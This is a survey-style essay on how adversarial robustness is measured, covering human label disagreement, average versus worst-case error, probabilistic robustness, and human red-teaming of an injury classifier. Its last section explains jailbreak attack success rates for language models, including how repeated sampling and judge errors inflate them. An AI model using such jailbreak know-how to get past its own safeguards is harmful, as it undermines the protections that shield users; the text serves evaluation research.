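Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that nobody knows $b$ for real data, so they propose a substitute that a researcher can compute from a test set. For each example, the researcher measures the distance to the nearest example with a different label and sets the radius to a fixed fraction of that distance. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels can't overlap. With a fraction of one half, the best classifier fails on none of the ten inputs at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the flawed one fails on four. This version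 is also less brittle, since with a fraction of 0.4 the classifier with its boundary at 5.01 passes on all ten.

The substitute works only if the dataset includes examples near the point where people change their answers, and the standard datasets mostly don't. Based on the distances Yang and colleagues measured, a fraction of one half would make every radius at least about 0.37 on MNIST and 27/255 on CIFAR-10. Some changes alter the label within smaller limits of 0.3 on MNIST and, according to Addepalli and colleagues, 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The adaptive limit would therefore be too large on both datasets.

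### Matching the votes at every changed input

The measures so far all judge a single answer. Pang and colleagues compare the probabilities that a classifier gives each class with the label distribution. Write $p(x)$ for the shares of people who give each answer at $x$, and $q(x)$ for the classifier's probabilities. The probabilistic version of standard robust error is

$$R_{\text{standard}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

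KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true shares. It is zero if they match and infinite if the classifier assigns zero probability to an answer that some people give.

Under this definition, even a classifier that reports the exact share of people who give each answer at every input, so that $q=p$, doesn't have the lowest robust error. On the line, 25% of people say "cat" at 4.5. If an attacker moves that input to 3.5, where nobody says "cat", the classifier correctly gives "cat" a probability of zero. The formula compares this zero with the original 25%, so the penalty is infinite. A classifier that answers "50% cat" everywhere never has a penalty above $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so its robust error is lower.

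Pang and colleagues remove the paradox by replacing $p(x)$ with $p(x')$:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

This measure is called the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. The classifier that reports the exact shares now scores zero, the lowest possible value. The perturbation set can include changes that alter the label, because the classifier's probabilities should change along with people's answers.

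The paradox doesn't depend on the infinite penalty, which comes from KL divergence. If the penalty is instead the squared difference between the two probabilities of "cat", the exact shares have a standard score of 0.067. A classifier whose probability rises evenly from 0 at 3.5 to 1 at 6.5 gets a better score, 0.060, although it misstates the vote shares almost everywhere in that range. Its probabilities change more gradually, so an attacker can't shift them as far. Pang and colleagues saw similar over-smoothing when they trained a small network on 60,000 samples from an artificial distribution. The network failed to learn the true shares under the standard objective but came close under SCORE.

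### How the two scores bound each other

If the penalty is a true distance $D$, such as the absolute difference between two probabilities, Pang and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{\text{standard}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{standard}}+C.$$

The constant is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p(x),p(x')\big)\Big],$$

which measures how much people's own answers change within the perturbation set. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The distance from $p(x')$ to $q(x')$ is at most the distance from $p(x')$ to $p(x)$ plus the distance from $p(x)$ to $q(x')$. Taking the worst case of each part and averaging over inputs gives the upper bound. The same rule, applied to the other two distances, gives the lower bound.

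On the line, $C$ is 0.15 if $D$ is the absolute difference in the probability of "cat". The classifier that reports exact shares has a standard score of 0.15 and a SCORE of zero. Another classifier, which gives "cat" a probability of zero below 5 and one above it, has the same standard score but a SCORE of 0.15. The bounds don't help much to distinguish them, since they allow any SCORE from zero to 0.30 when the standard score is 0.15.

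The lower bound implies that if a network's standard score falls below $C$, its SCORE must be at least the difference between them, so lowering the standard score further moves the network away from people's answers. In one of Pang and colleagues' artificial examples, $C$ was about 0.12. SCORE fell until the standard score reached about that level, then rose while the standard score kept falling. They suggest that this helps explain why adversarially trained networks overfit, but don't call the explanation conclusive. Nobody can compute $C$ precisely for real photographs, so a trainer can't just stop when the standard score reaches it.

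Minimising SCORE directly is also impractical because it requires knowing how the label distribution changes with each pixel, and Pang and colleagues found their estimates of this too noisy to use. They instead kept the original labels in adversarial training and replaced KL divergence with squared error, which their bounds support. For a small CIFAR-10 network, this change raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.41% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.46% to 82.13%. With another training method, it raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44% and ordinary accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%.

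These gains are useful but are little evidence of whether a network follows people's answers on altered pictures. For testing, Pang and colleagues reduce each label distribution to its most common answer, which turns SCORE into error-region risk. They then assume that this answer never changes within the perturbation set, which turns the measure back into standard robust error. On the line, that assumption fails for every input between 4 and 6.

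### Accepting minority answers or no answer

Majority labels treat an answer that 51% of people give as right and one that 49% give as wrong. A more lenient measure would accept any answer that at least a share $\tau$ of people give at the altered input:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[p_{f(x')}(x')<\tau\big]\Big].$$

The term $p_{f(x')}(x')$ is the share of people who agree with the classifier's answer. If $\tau$ is 10%, the best classifier on the line has no failures. The flawed classifier labels inputs up to 7 as "not cat", but fewer than 10% of people agree with that label above 5.8. An attacker can move any input between 4.8 and 8 into the range from 5.8 to 7, so the flawed classifier's error is 32%.

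A classifier could put its boundary anywhere between 4.2 and 5.8 and still score zero. This makes sense if "cat" is vague in that range, because none of those boundaries is a mistake. It makes less sense for a blurred photograph of an animal, because a classifier could score zero with a guess that nine people in ten reject.

The lenient measure also needs a fairly large panel. At a $\tau$ of 10%, one voter's mistake is enough to make a wrong answer acceptable on a panel of ten, while six voters would have to make the same mistake on a panel of 51.

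Sometimes people can't label an input at all. Tramèr and colleagues put such inputs in a separate "garbage class", and Addepalli and colleagues would let a classifier give them any label. Diochnos and colleagues say that "I do not know" would have been a plausible reply to the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues showed to hurried viewers.

A classifier could also be allowed to abstain. Suppose the best classifier on the line gives no answer between 4 and 6, and abstentions don't count as errors. With one random person's answer as the recorded label, its standard robust error falls from 20% to 5%. However, an attacker can make it abstain on any input between 3 and 7, which is 40% of inputs. A classifier that always abstains would have no errors, so anyone who scores a classifier this way must also report how often an attacker can make it abstain.

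### The measures compared on the line

The table shows each measure for the two classifiers, with an attacker who can move an input by up to 1. All the revised measures use majority labels except the last, which uses vote shares. SCORE is missing because it needs probabilities.

| What counts as a failure | Says "cat" above 5 | Says "cat" above 7 | What the measure needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
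| An answer that differs from the recorded label | 20% | 30% | One label per test input |
| An answer that differs from the majority's at the changed input | 0% | 40% | The majority's answer at every reachable input |
| The same, but only for changes that keep the majority's answer | 0% | 30% | The majority's answer at every reachable input |
| Less stability than the best classifier has | 0% | 50% | The best classifier's boundary |
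| An answer that fewer than one person in ten gives at the changed input | 0% | 32% | Vote shares at every reachable input |

Every measure ranks the two classifiers in the same order, so standard robust error is enough to choose between them. The revised measures better show how much room for improvement is left. Judged by standard robust error, the best classifier still seems to need fixing on a fifth of the inputs, although in the majority's view it needs no fixing.

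With larger limits, the choice of measure can also affect the ranking. At a limit of 2.6, the classifier that never predicts "cat" has a standard robust error of 50%, slightly lower than the best classifier's 52%. When predictions are judged against the majority label at the changed input, its error is 76% and the best classifier's is still zero.

### Why a human-aligned distance is as hard as the task

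The usual objection to these measures is that people have labelled the test pictures but not the altered ones. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition typically impossible to measure for this reason. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) sets it aside for the same reason. Learning theorists still use standard robust error, as in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

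Researchers would not need labels for altered pictures if they could set a limit on a distance that was small only when people would give two pictures the same label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining such a distance is as hard as the original task. They call a distance aligned with people if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one.

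Anyone who had such an aligned distance for the ten CIFAR-10 classes could use it to build a perfect classifier. They could keep one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest example. A new picture of a cat would be closer to the cat example than to the other nine, so the label would always be right.

It is just as easy to get an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. The distance between two pictures is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who can solve one problem can therefore solve the other, so a researcher with an aligned distance could build a perfect classifier and would hardly need to test others for robustness.

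The definition also assumes that each picture has one correct label. On the line with majority labels, an aligned distance would have to place 4.9 closer to 0 than to 5.1, even though 45% of people say "cat" at 4.9, 55% at 5.1 and nobody at 0. Where people disagree, even a perfectly aligned distance would misrepresent how similarly they judge two pictures.

### What it would take to collect the labels

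The revised measures are still usable, even though the proof rules out an easy automatic substitute for people. To show that a classifier fails on a picture, a researcher needs a human label for only one altered version. An attack can find a candidate automatically, and people can then judge it. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for all 2,629 pictures on which their network failed.

Collecting ten opinions on each of the 2,629 attacked pictures would cost only about $630 at the rate Reznik and colleagues paid. They paid people $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, in which each person gave 168 of the judgements used in the analysis, or about 2.4 cents per judgement. Choosing among ten classes would probably take longer than the two-way choice in their study, which would raise the cost. The bigger inconvenience is that attacks produce different pictures for each network, so every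 new leaderboard entry would need a new round of labelling.

Over-invariant errors are harder to find, because the search must find changes that people notice but that leave the network's output the same. The automatic search by Tramèr and colleagues took minutes per digit and was much less successful than a person with an image editor when the limit was 0.4. An estimate of error-region risk therefore depends on how much human effort goes into the search, and a low estimate may only reflect too little effort.

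A more serious problem with error-region risk is that researchers can use human labels to prove that a classifier has failed, but not to certify that it never will. For standard robust error, a verifier needs only one label and checks that the classifier gives it throughout the perturbation set. For error-region risk, it would need the correct label everywhere in that set, and people can label only a tiny part of it.

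Addepalli and colleagues use automatic stand-ins for people during training. To find changes that should alter the label, they attack the network with a larger limit and use its own prediction in place of a person's. To find changes that should keep the label, they penalise visible differences, using a perceptual distance that compares how a network responds to the two pictures. This distance could separate the two kinds of change only when it was computed with an adversarially trained network rather than a standard one. Using stand-ins is reasonable for training but risky for scoring, because a stand-in that makes the same mistakes as the tested network would hide them.

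### Existing human-labelled benchmarks

Some projects have collected human judgements of attacked inputs, mostly to check that the attacks are valid. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures overlaid with geometric masks, with 25 pictures at each level of difficulty. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. This is good evidence that the masks usually preserve the label, but 25 pictures per level are too few to estimate how often the masks fail to preserve it.

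Benchmark makers who work with text have found far more invalid attacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) reports that about 90% of the automatic changes made in building AdvGLUE, a widely used benchmark of altered texts, altered the meaning or divided the annotators. The paper's own procedure keeps an altered text only if every annotator rates it 4 or 5 out of 5 for acceptability.

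In *TaeBench* (2024), annotators judged about 3,400 altered texts for toxicity and naturalness, and the researchers trained models on these labels to help filter about 940,000 others. The labels came from unanimous votes, or from an extra person when annotators disagreed, and the researchers removed texts marked "unsure".

This filtering makes standard robust error fairer by removing the inputs that people disagree about. To test the revised measures, researchers would need to keep those inputs and record how the votes split. The dataset by Reznik and colleagues includes every vote and whether each person was certain, hesitating or guessing. But its generated pictures aren't altered versions of test photographs, so nobody can compute robust error from them. Tramèr and colleagues released human labels for digits altered within a fixed limit, which is closer to what the revised measures need,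 but the labels cover only a few hundred digits.

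## Worst-case and average-case measures and the purposes they serve

Most of the revised measures still count an input as failed because of a single bad change. Whether they should depends on what the score is for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for measuring robustness. The classifier may have to withstand a real attacker, such as a spammer. Its users may want to know how badly it could fail by accident. Or researchers may want to compare machines with people, because changes that hardly affect a person can ruin a network's accuracy.

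Comparing networks with people requires a worst-case measure. A network trained on random noise can handle such noise well but fail under almost every deliberate attack, so a test with random changes would make its robustness look far closer to a person's than it is. The comparison also requires people's answers to the altered pictures, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of these pictures no longer match their recorded labels.

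For the other two purposes, the right measure depends on how the change arises. An attacker looks for the worst change, while an accidental change happens by chance.

### Average error when chance picks the change

A self-driving car's camera adds noise to every picture, but nobody chooses the noise to cause a mistake. For such cases, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* replaces the maximum in robust error with an average. For an input $x$ with recorded label $y$, let

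$$e(x,y)=\Pr_{x'}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

be the share of changed versions that the classifier gets wrong when chance draws $x'$ from the perturbation set. The average error is the mean of $e(x,y)$ over all inputs. Robust error instead counts every input for which $e(x,y)$ is above zero.

Suppose that every change between $-1$ and $+1$ on the line is equally likely. An input at 4.5 lands above 5 a quarter of the time, so the best classifier gets 25% of the changed versions wrong if the input's label is "not cat" and 75% wrong if it is "cat". A quarter of people say "cat" at 4.5, so the average error there is 37.5%, whereas robust error counts the input as a certain failure. Over the whole line, the best classifier has an average error of 6.7%, compared with a robust error of 20%.

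The two measures can rank classifiers differently. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of networks that diagnose disease from scans, which contain random noise because hospitals use different and imperfect equipment. One network withstands every allowed change on 80% of scans, but random noise often makes it misdiagnose the rest. Another withstands 95% of random changes overall, but there are many more scans on which at least one allowed change makes it fail. If "often" means half the time, the first network misdiagnoses 10% of noisy scans and the second 5%. The first network has the lower robust error, but the second would harm fewer patients.

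The average is also much easier to estimate. With a large test set, one random change per input is usually enough, because the estimation errors for individual inputs cancel out. The paper presents the average as a complement to robust error.

An average-case measure requires someone to decide how likely each change is. According to the paper, real noise usually can't be modeled accurately, but networks trained for one kind of noise also performed well on others. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately cautious estimate for when the distribution of changes is unknown.

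A more basic weakness of random tests is that they seldom find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion tests without a failure. If a determined adversary can't make the system fail, that is good evidence that it won't fail by chance.

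A system that never fails by accident may still fail against an adversary, who can find failures too unlikely to happen by chance. Whether a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the system and how much harm one failure does. Even where failures kill people, the acceptable rate need not be zero. Aviation certification, for example, requires the probability of a safety violation to stay below a set threshold.

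### Measures between the average and the maximum

Robust error ignores how common the failing changes are, and the average ignores how they are spread over the inputs. For example, a thousand inputs that each fail on 0.1% of changes add as much to the average as a single input that fails on all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise, called probabilistic robustness, which tolerates errors on a small share $\rho$ of the allowed changes. The error is then

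$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[e(x,y)>\rho\big]\Big].$$

With a tolerance of 10%, an input at 4.1 on the line passes if its label is "not cat", because only 5% of changes take it above 5. An input at 4.5 still fails whichever label it has. The best classifier's error is $(1-\rho)^2/5$ for tolerances below one half, which gives 16.2% at a tolerance of 10%. As the tolerance approaches one half, the error approaches 5%, which is the error when inputs are not changed.

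Robey and colleagues compare their measure with one that Rice and colleagues proposed in 2021. When each answer is simply right or wrong, Rice and colleagues' measure is the mean of $e(x,y)^{1/q}$, where $q$ is a chosen number of at least 1. If $q$ is 1, the measure is the average error, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst case. An input that the classifier gets wrong under 1% of changes contributes 1% when $q$ is 1, 10% when $q$ is 2 and 63% when $q$ is 10. Robey and colleagues object that this measure is hard to compute during training and that nobody can say what a particular $q$ means for a classifier's robustness, whereas the meaning of a 1% tolerance is obvious.

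| Measure | Says "cat" above 5 | Says "cat" above 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 20% |
| Average over random changes | 6.7% | 20% |
| Rice and colleagues, $q=2$ | 10.7% | 23.3% |
| Tolerance of 10% | 16.2% | 28% |
| Worst case | 20% | 30% |

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause much of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, so ignoring them should let a classifier become robust while losing less accuracy. When they required a classifier to be right on 99% of the allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.

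### Why tolerance raises the ceiling

In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) extend their work on label uncertainty to this measure. They prove that the highest probabilistic robust accuracy any classifier can reach never falls as the tolerance grows, and that it always lies between the maximum for worst-case accuracy and the maximum for ordinary accuracy.

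Their proof starts from the best classifier under this measure, which gives each input the most common answer among its neighbours. They tested this by taking a vote among each trained network's predictions for 100 random neighbours of each input. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255 and a tolerance of 10%, voting raised one network's accuracy from 76.07% to 81.38%. It raised the accuracy of a network trained with the method by Robey and colleagues from 90.63% to 90.77%.

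For high-dimensional data such as images, Zhang and Sun estimate that the ceiling is close to the one for ordinary accuracy and more than 27% higher than the worst-case ceiling. The true difference is probably smaller, because their worst-case ceiling for CIFAR-10 is almost certainly too low, but the worst-case ceiling is undoubtedly the lower of the two. In their experiments, the first few points of tolerance raised the ceiling most.

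A formula from the same paper explains why so little tolerance helps so much. If the best classifier under this measure passes an input, its answer is sure to stay the same for every change up to a smaller limit,

$$\varepsilon\big(1-(2\rho)^{1/n}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the original limit and $n$ is the number of values in the input. On the line, $n$ is 1, so a tolerance of 10% still guarantees the answer for every change up to 0.8, which is most of the original limit. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the same tolerance guarantees the answer only up to 0.05% of the limit. If the limit is two brightness levels, that is a thousandth of one level. Brightness levels are whole numbers, so the guarantee covers no altered picture at all. A high score with tolerance therefore says almost nothing about deliberate attacks.

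Tolerance doesn't make the measure fairer to inputs that people already disagree about. It applies to changes in the input, not to dissenting people, so the input at 4.5 fails just as it does under robust error. Label-changing perturbations, by contrast, will almost never be drawn at random within the standard limits, since even much larger random noise hardly affects how people label a photograph. Average and probabilistic measures therefore rarely penalise a classifier for changing its label when people would change theirs, but they also rarely reveal a classifier that ignores a real change of class.

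Researchers have kept working on both kinds of measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument that training for the worst case is too conservative, and *PRBench* (2025) offers a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a new way to train for probabilistic robustness. It also reports that an earlier method, which adds random changes during training, left networks with almost no worst-case robustness. In the same year, De Palma, as well as Melis and colleagues, worked on proofs that cover every allowed change.

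### Attackers can try again

A small failure rate gives little protection against someone who can repeat an attempt. Suppose a filter for banned pictures misses one in every thousand random variations of a particular picture. An attacker who uploads 5,000 variations, each with an independent chance of getting through, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

A tolerance of 10% is far worse, because an attacker who makes 44 random attempts on a picture that only just passes has a 99% chance of success.

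If one attempt succeeds on an input with probability $e(x,y)$, an attacker with $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-e(x,y))^N$. The mean of this probability over all inputs equals the average error when $N=1$ and approaches robust error as $N$ grows. On the line, the best classifier's error is 6.7% for one attempt, 16.7% for ten and 19.6% for a hundred. A website that closes an account after a few rejected uploads can keep $N$ small, and an average may then be a reasonable guide.

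Most attackers don't have to guess at random. Someone with a copy of the classifier can search at home for a version of an input that it gets wrong, and upload only that one. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers do, because such secrets rarely last. If the search can find a version that fails, it doesn't matter whether one in ten versions fails or one in a billion. The worst-case measure is therefore the right choice for security.

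In Go, nobody disputes the correct outcome, since the rules determine who has won. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) studied programs that play far better than people on average but lose to an opponent program that uses a particular strategy, which is simple enough for people to understand and copy. After extra training, one program never lost to the original opponent. The researchers then trained the opponent further against the improved program, and the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The programs played excellently on average but still had a serious weakness that an opponent could find repeatedly, and ambiguity about the correct outcome did not cause it.

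### Real attackers rarely need tiny changes

The argument for the maximum does not determine which changes belong in the perturbation set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, but found no convincing example, and the attackers they describe face quite different constraints.

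| Attack | What the attacker has to preserve | Can the attacker choose the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | Viewers can still enjoy the match | No |
| Sending spam | The advertisement | Yes |
| Spreading malware | The program still does its damage | Yes |
| Getting past face recognition while guards watch | A face that looks ordinary | Yes, with any disguise |
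| Unlocking a stolen phone with a false face | Nothing | Yes |

People who stream films and sports illegally crop the video or film a television screen to evade detection, and their viewers put up with it. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could design a subtle pattern of stickers, but could also knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign classifier is better if it resists faint patterns but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

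Their objection also applies to robust error, because it is an average over inputs. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one that fails. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench mislabels 6.32% of the unaltered test pictures, so an attacker who tried these at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find a mistake. Lowering robust error from 60% to 26% makes little difference to this attacker.

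Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to small changes matches real threats poorly, but defend the limit as a first step because a classifier that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly treats worst-case error under limited changes as a simpler stand-in for the real goal, on which researchers can practise getting worst-case guarantees.

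This defence works for genuine mistakes. An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so a stronger attacker can cause any mistake that a small change causes. The defence doesn't work when the altered picture has changed class. When most viewers and the network both said "dog" for a picture that began as a horse, the failure revealed no weakness that a stronger attacker could use to pass off a recognisable horse as a dog.

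### When an attacker gains from ambiguity

Many of the attackers in the table would be worse off if their input were ambiguous. Nobody would pay for a boxing match too distorted to follow, and an advertisement that half its readers can't recognise sells less. These attackers have reason to keep the correct label clear, so a test of their attacks should leave out changes that alter the label or make people disagree about it.

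In other cases, an ambiguous input does no harm. Suppose a website sorts animal photographs by species, and someone alters a picture until half the visitors see a horse and half see a deer. Whichever of the two labels the website gives it, half the visitors would have chosen the same one. The person who altered the picture has gained no more than they would have by submitting an unaltered but blurry photograph.

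Ambiguity matters more when one kind of error costs much more than the other. Imagine that the inputs on the line are pictures uploaded to a website, and replace "cat" with "harmful". Suppose that leaving up a harmful picture costs nine times as much as removing a harmless one, and treat the share $p$ of people who call a picture harmful as the probability that it is. Removing the picture is then the better choice when

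$$9p>1-p,$$

or whenever more than 10% of people call it harmful. On the line, this means removing every picture above 4.2.

The filter should remove the picture at 4.5, even though three-quarters of people call it harmless. Every measure based on majority labels would count removing it as an error. If removing a harmless picture counts as a loss of 1, a filter that follows the majority, removing only pictures above 5, has an average loss of 0.25 per picture. Moving the boundary to 4.2 lowers the average loss to 0.09. This doesn't change how much people disagree about whether the picture is harmless, but they can still agree on what to do with it.

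An attacker can still get a picture past the stricter filter by altering it. For example, the attacker can move a picture from 5.1, where 55% of people call it harmful, to 4.1, where the filter will leave it up. Only 5% of people call the altered picture harmful, but standard robust error with majority labels would still count leaving it up as a failure, because most people call the original harmful.

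In malware filtering, too, some errors matter more than others. Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones that the filter blocks. A measure for such a filter should count only the first kind of error, or at least weight the two kinds differently.

### Guaranteeing only against clear failures

Another response to ambiguity is to demand perfection only where the right answer is obvious. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest around this idea in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Entrants submit classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle", or give no answer. Attackers have full access to each classifier and may submit any picture, made by any method. An attack succeeds only if every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows one of the two objects and the classifier confidently names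 the other.

A single successful attack defeats a classifier. The first classifier to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money. To stop entrants from submitting a classifier that always abstains, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

On the line, no attacker could defeat the best classifier under these rules, because it is right about every input on which people are unanimous. An attacker could defeat the flawed classifier with any input between 6 and 7, which everybody calls a cat. No attacker could defeat a classifier with its boundary anywhere between 4 and 6, so the owner of a filter could still choose 4.2 based on how harmful each kind of error is. The contest also avoids having to label whole perturbation sets, since judges look only at the pictures that attackers submit.

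Zhang and Sun's strictest rule counted an input against the classifier if even one judge dissented, whereas here a single dissent means the classifier's error is not counted. The panel therefore has to be small. If each judge mislabels 2% of clear pictures, three judges would still agree on 94% of them, but a panel as large as CIFAR-10H's would reject most valid attacks because at least one judge had slipped.

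Paul Christiano, one of the contest's designers, has proposed a similar standard for AI systems in general. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes it as a requirement that a system always behave "acceptably". Many behaviours besides the best one count as acceptable, but the term must be defined so that a system that always behaves acceptably and does well on average is good enough for us. The requirement must also not make the system much harder to build.

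The second condition is plausible if a system can keep well away from anything that might be a disaster. It doesn't have to find the exact boundary between harmful and harmless, because it can refuse everything near that boundary. Disagreement also causes less trouble here than it does for robust error, because people who disagree about where harm begins may still agree about the worst cases, and the system can treat the cases they dispute with caution.

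Caution is not always an option, however. A driver has to decide whether to brake, and braking for every doubtful shape would also cause accidents. Harm can also build up from many borderline decisions, none of them a clear failure. And surviving a contest for 90 days shows that nobody found a clear failure in that time, but one may still exist.

### How long it takes to find a failure

Researchers who can't rule out every failure can still measure how hard failures are to find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), which reports on a project Christiano proposed. They distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what counts, from high-stakes settings, where the aim is to avoid even one catastrophic failure.

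For their test, the researchers pretended that any injury in a story was a catastrophe. A language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. Contractors labelled examples as injurious, not injurious or "Unsure". During training, the researchers treated "Unsure" as injurious, which is the cautious choice when missing an injury is the worse error.

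They also made the final filter so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, yet readers who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally well. This supports Christiano's second condition, at least for a task in which the system can try another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues say that more open-ended tasks still need testing.

Contractors looked for weaknesses by rewriting texts until the texts contained an injury that the classifier missed. Some used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then trained the classifier on the successful attacks and measured how long new attacks took.

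| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test texts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The two classifiers were indistinguishable on the test set of 100,033 texts. An intermediate version missed three injuries instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The search times clearly improved, although the last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

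Search time suits security better than an average does because it measures how long an attacker has to work. Even so, 26 minutes is not much protection against a motivated attacker. The times also don't describe the strict final filter. A rewritten text counted as a success if the classifier gave it an injury score below 0.05, but the final filter rejected anything above about 0.002, so it would have blocked some of the successful attacks.

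The measure also depends on what counts as a failure. Contractors tended to produce borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. A researcher picked the most serious of ten successful attacks on each classifier. The one against the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the one against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had already died. If only clear injuries had counted, the contractors would presumably have needed longer to find failures, and the improvement might have looked larger or smaller.

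The searchers' skill also matters. When members of the research team used the same tool, they found failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. The 26-minute figure therefore depends as much on these contractors as on the classifier, and a score of this kind means little unless readers know who searched, what tools they used and how clear a failure they were looking for.

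## Language models and disagreement over what counts as a failure

Ziegler and colleagues had to decide what counted as an injury before they could time how long people took to find a failure. Anyone who tests a chatbot has to make a similar decision for every rule it is supposed to follow. A chatbot's language model answers in free text, and its developer's policy forbids certain replies, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a forbidden reply.

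The usual score for resistance to jailbreaks is the attack success rate. Testers start with a list of requests that the model should refuse and try to get a forbidden reply to each one. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether a reply breaks the policy. Write $q_i$ for the $i$-th request, $r_{i1},\dots,r_{iK}$ for the replies to $K$ tries at it, and $J(r,q)$ for the verdict, which is 1 if the judge flags the reply and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests,

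$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K}J(r_{ik},q_i).$$

Like robust error, this is an average over inputs of a maximum over the attacker's options.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A test picture | A request the model should refuse |
| What the attacker may do | Make any change in the perturbation set | Usually anything |
| What counts as a failure | An answer that differs from the recorded label | A reply that the judge flags |

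### No fixed limit and no recorded label

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that both replacements make the score much harder to interpret. A limit on changes makes sense for pictures because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker turns a cat into a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake. A forbidden reply is forbidden however the user words the request, so researchers nearly always let the attacker write any text.

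Without a limit on the text an attacker can use, the true maximum is not very informative. It counts a request as failed if any possible text gets a forbidden reply, and Rando and colleagues note that most models still produce harmful replies under attack. Most models would therefore score close to 100%. Published rates are lower because testers stop after a limited number of tries, so the rates partly measure how hard the testers worked. It is also unclear which successful attacks should count, since a user who pastes in a harmful text and gets the model to repeat it has learned nothing new.

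A separate problem is that nobody can label a language model's replies before a test, as people did with CIFAR-10 pictures, because the replies don't exist until the model writes them. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and even people struggle to judge some replies. A reader without expert knowledge, for example, can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

The number of tries alone can determine which attack looks more successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 replies to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack generated only one. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

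Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. The judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the 83% may be mistakes, because the judge had 50 chances per request to flag a harmless reply.

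### How the maximum collects judging errors

Suppose a model never gives a forbidden reply, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. A tester makes 100 independent tries at a request and reports a success if the judge flags any of them. The chance of a reported success is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Over a long list of requests, this perfectly safe model would have an attack success rate of about 63%. With the same judge but only one try per request, the rate would be 1%.

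| Tries per request | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% | Judge wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
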